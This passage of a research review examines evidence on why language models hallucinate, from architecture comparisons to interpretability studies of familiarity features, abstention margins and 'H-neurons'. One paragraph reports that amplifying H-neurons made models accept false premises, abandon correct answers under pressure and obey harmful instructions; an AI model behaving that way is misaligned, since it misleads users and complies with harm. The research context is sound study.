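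*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) had a diffusion model called Dimple describe images in two different writing orders, with the same weights. In its usual order, 19.6% of the objects it mentioned weren't in the picture. When it wrote from left to right, this fell to 16.2%. But another diffusion model, Dream-VL, had the lowest rate of all the models tested, at 11.7%. These results show that a model can hallucinate without writing from left to right.

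### An ideal comparison

Most of these pairs differ in training text, size or tuning as well as in architecture, and any of these can change the hallucination rate by more than the gap between the paired models. Allen-Zhu's design avoids most of this problem. Within each size, the models had the same depth and width and were trained on the same text, the learning rate was tuned separately for each model, and all were tested before any post-training. However, the design does not measure hallucination, because it records right answers without separating false answers from abstentions.

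A decisive experiment would train a transformer and a recurrent network on text that mentions invented people, each a known number of times, and then ask both models about these people and about others who never appear in the text. It would count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, both for the base models and after identical post-training that rewards abstaining. If the architecture premise is right, the transformer should give more false answers than a recurrent network that has learned as many facts, even after this post-training. Separate runs would change the training objective but keep the same network.

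Allen-Zhu estimates that one run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens would cost about $100,000. The experiment could start much smaller, with the invented biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used to train a transformer with less than a hundredth as many parameters. The obvious first step is to train a recurrent network on these biographies and measure whether it is as overconfident as the transformer about people who were not in the training data.

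## Evidence from inside the network

A false answer doesn't reveal whether the network had information that could have prevented it. When a chatbot makes up a birthday, its internal vectors might look the same as for a birthday it has learned, or they might differ in a way that doesn't affect the answer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the vectors whether the answer will be false, but a successful probe shows only a correlation. To test cause and effect, they can change the vectors while the model runs and observe how the answer changes. One way to do this, called steering, is to add a vector in a chosen direction. If the added vector is large enough, however, it can change the answer in ways that never happen in ordinary use.

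Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder for both, a small extra network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by what the texts or images that activate it have in common, such as a sport or a famous name.

### Concepts found in noise

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, gave transformers input with little or no structure. They first gave 1.3 million images of random noise to CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions. They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's vectors for the noise, then tested the features they learned on 50,000 photographs. Many features each responded to photographs that shared a clear theme, although the autoencoders had never trained on a photograph. Some features could also control the output. When the researchers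 added the direction of one such feature to the vectors for 32 unrelated images, CLIP's label switched to that feature's theme for all 32.

Suresh and colleagues then shuffled ordinary text. Putting single words in random order activated an average of 81 extra features in the ninth layer of Pythia, a small language model. Shuffling longer blocks of words had less effect, and shuffled images produced a similar pattern. They conclude that transformers impose familiar concepts on input that lacks structure. But these autoencoders had trained on ordinary text, so they may simply need more features to rebuild the unusual vectors that shuffled text produces.

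In the test of hallucination, Gemma 2B summarised 1,006 ordinary articles, and another program scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). The features active while Gemma processed the article explained about 27% of the variation in these scores. They also predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Prediction worked best with features from layer 11 and failed with those from layer 18.

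The researchers set the ten most predictive of 16,384 features to zero. In the quarter of summaries with the highest hallucination scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This suggests that the features contribute to hallucination, but summaries that start at 0.91 have far more room to improve than to get worse, so many other changes to the network might also lower their average. The prediction relied on which features were active, not how many, so it doesn't connect hallucination to the extra features in shuffled text.

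The vision results bear on the combined claim because they show that neither unbounded sequences nor next-token prediction is necessary for a model to represent concepts when given noise. CLIP did this even though its images had a fixed size and its training didn't involve predicting the next token. Suresh and colleagues expect hallucination to increase with longer sequences, but leave this for future work.

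### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Noise is an extreme case of input a model knows nothing about, and an unfamiliar name is a more common one. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched for features that responded to only one of the two groups.

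One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". This pattern held for all four types of name. The second feature also responded more often to songs released after the model's training data ended.

The interventions used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss.

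Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. Some attention heads, which are components of a layer, carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name feature made them attend less to famous names too, which would make it harder for the model to retrieve what it has learned about those names.

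These pushes were about twice as large as the vectors they altered. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the same features at values that occur naturally. They copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one, and calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\text{abstention after copying} - \text{abstention before copying}}{\text{abstention on unknown names} - \text{abstention on known names}}$$

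Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known names and 60% about unknown ones. If copying the feature's value raises abstention on known names from 10% to 12%, $\rho$ is 2/50, or 0.04. A $\rho$ of 1 would mean the feature alone reproduces the whole difference.

Copying reproduced only a small fraction of the difference for both published features. Abstention rose strongly only when Che and Li pushed the unknown-name feature beyond its natural range. The test can detect larger effects, since a set of features for matching verbs to singular and plural subjects passed it in another model.

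Che and Li also tried a broader direction, the average difference between the vectors for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the value for unknown names had a strong effect, but replacing it with the value for known names had a weak one. This could happen if other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, copying in the value for unknown names had the weaker effect. Familiarity therefore seems to influence abstention, but the two features that Ferrando and colleagues found carry little of that influence in normal use.

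### From a name to an answer

Anthropic traced a related process in Claude 3.5 Haiku and summarised the work in a 2025 blog post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Its researchers estimated which features raise or lower the activity of others, then changed some features to test those estimates.

In one example, a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. By default, the chat format also activates features that the researchers labelled "can't answer", and the unfamiliar name strengthens them. They outweigh the features for naming a sport, so Claude apologises and says that it can't find a record of this person.

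If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activate a group of features labelled "known answer". That group suppresses the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball".

When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down in the question about Jordan sometimes made Claude's reply sound uncertain. However, turning up the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The changes also usually had to be large compared with the features' natural activity, the same weakness Che and Li found in the Gemma experiments.

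The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in the question about Karpathy, Claude declined that question too.

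This may explain some invented references, which the singleton argument doesn't. The author's name may be familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even if the model can't recall a title. A familiarity signal also doesn't protect against facts that a model has learned wrongly. In the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

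The Claude study covers one model and a few examples that the researchers chose because their method worked on them. They report many other cases where the method gave no satisfactory explanation. The study therefore shows one way a hallucination can arise, but not how many of Claude's hallucinations arise that way.

### When the signal doesn't change the answer

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* gives a broader measure of how often models answer despite an internal sign that they shouldn't. It covers ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote anything, the researchers compared the scores of the likeliest token that would begin an answer and the likeliest that would begin an abstention:

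$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The sign of $\Delta$ correctly predicted whether the models would answer (positive) or abstain (negative) 97.6% of the time. In one unanswerable case, Qwen 3.5 4B had a $\Delta$ of 3.25, so the token that began an answer was $e^{3.25}$, or about 26, times as probable as the one that began an abstention.

The margin did contain information about whether a question was answerable. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 across models and datasets. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Even so, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

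The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the network's attention heads and feedforward layers. In the median model, about 5% of these components had a clear causal effect on the margin. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. The effect of the components that favoured abstaining was often too small to reverse the result.

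A tenfold increase in the output of the components that favoured answering almost eliminated needless abstentions. But multiplying the output of the other group by as much as 1,000 hardly reduced the number of answers to unanswerable questions. Strengthening the existing signal is therefore not enough to make a model abstain when it should.

A small classifier that received each component's activity separately chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. It also transferred to new sets of questions. This is good evidence that the network contains useful information that it loses when it adds the components' contributions together. But the classifier had the advantage of training on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. The unanswerable questions also had no definite answer or lacked the necessary text, and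 detecting that is different from detecting that the model never learned a fact, such as someone's birthday.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) is closer to the birthday problem because it tests whether models distinguish real names from invented ones. It found a familiarity signal in all four model families it measured, but only Gemma 4 ever declined to answer. Models with extra pretraining on Polish text had a more finely graded signal than Gemma 4. However, one of them, PLLuM, gave 1,600 answers without a recognisable refusal, so the extra pretraining hadn't taught it to use the signal.

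*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a wider gap between internal information and behaviour. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about validity, although half the correct answers were "no". A probe on its vectors was right 89.8% of the time. However, the paper attributes much of the probe's success to the candidate sentences themselves, since negating a sentence changes how plausible it is. By contrast, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that hidden states mostly don't contain more knowledge than the model's answers show. Probes can outperform answers in particular cases, but a model that hallucinates does not necessarily encode the correct answer.

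### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of hallucination in individual neurons, the units of the feedforward networks. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and selected, for each model, 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly. They measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to its layer's whole output. They then used a classifier designed to use few neurons to pick those that best separated false answers from true ones. These neurons, which they call H-neurons, made up less than 0.1% of all neurons.

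The table shows how often classifiers correctly distinguished hallucinated responses from faithful ones. The comparison used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia, H-neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented things, H-neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
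| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

H-neurons outperformed random neurons in every test except the one on invented things in Llama 3.1 8B. But in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that the signal isn't specific to one set of neurons. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B with a slightly different method. Of the 22 neurons they selected across three sets of questions, 19 correlated strongly with neurons that the classifier had left out. Resampling the training data also changed which neurons the classifier picked.

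The signal may not carry over to very different tasks either. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on each of six subjects. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. However, they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even when the task was to find security flaws in code or judge the tone of financial news, and these errors may have different causes. Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer between two sets of factual questions, where a classifier trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical answers.

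The interventions give much weaker results than the predictions. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers under pressure and obey harmful instructions. The researchers call this over-compliance and suggest that hallucination is one form of it. But these tests don't show whether turning the neurons down reduces false answers to ordinary factual questions.

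Vaddi and Vaddi tested that more directly. Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activity changed it by even less. Neither effect was statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues found a significant effect, but accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2% when they switched the neurons off. If the neurons caused hallucination, accuracy should have risen. More likely, they help the model produce answers in general, both true and false.

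On medical questions, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found that changing the selected neurons had barely more effect than changing random ones. None of its 16 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Together, these results suggest that H-neurons can help detect some hallucinations, but there is little evidence that these neurons cause them.

### Whether pretraining creates the signal

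Gao and colleagues also tested whether H-neurons first appear in pretraining or post-training. Classifiers trained on the post-trained models predicted hallucination better than chance in all six base models. In most of the models, post-training changed the weights of H-neurons less than those of other neurons. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons originate in pretraining and attribute them to next-token prediction.

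The conclusion about timing is reasonable, and other studies support it. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on a base model. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a simple classifier scored an average of 0.951 at detecting hallucinations from the vectors of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and 0.959 after instruction tuning, so post-training didn't create most of this signal. The paper also reports that steering a Qwen model in opposite directions had opposite effects on its answers, but this was a pilot on one model and one dataset.

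A signal that predicts errors can help a network avoid them, so the timing doesn't show that next-token prediction causes hallucination. Likelihood training even favours networks that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In the earlier example of birthplaces, spreading probability evenly has the lower loss for someone the network hasn't learned about, but a confident prediction has the lower loss for someone it has, so the network must represent the difference to do well on both.

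But the objective rewards abstention only where the training text contains it. A sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" will almost always continue with a sport. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed this opening with "Pickleball" when given it without the chat format. Post-training can connect the signal to a different response. For example, Gemma 2's developers included refusals in its fine-tuning data to reduce hallucination.

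These experiments count against the strongest version of the likelihood premise, that a model trained on likelihood can't distinguish what it has learned from what merely sounds typical. The models tested can make that distinction at least partly, so some hallucinations result from how the network uses this information. The objective still contributes, because it doesn't by itself teach a model to abstain when it is uncertain.

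The signal is also incomplete. Besides the features for names, Ferrando and colleagues found one that seems to represent uncertainty, but it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.73. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, an association error such as the one about Elton John could look much like a correct answer inside the network, and a model would still make it even if it used its familiarity signal perfectly.
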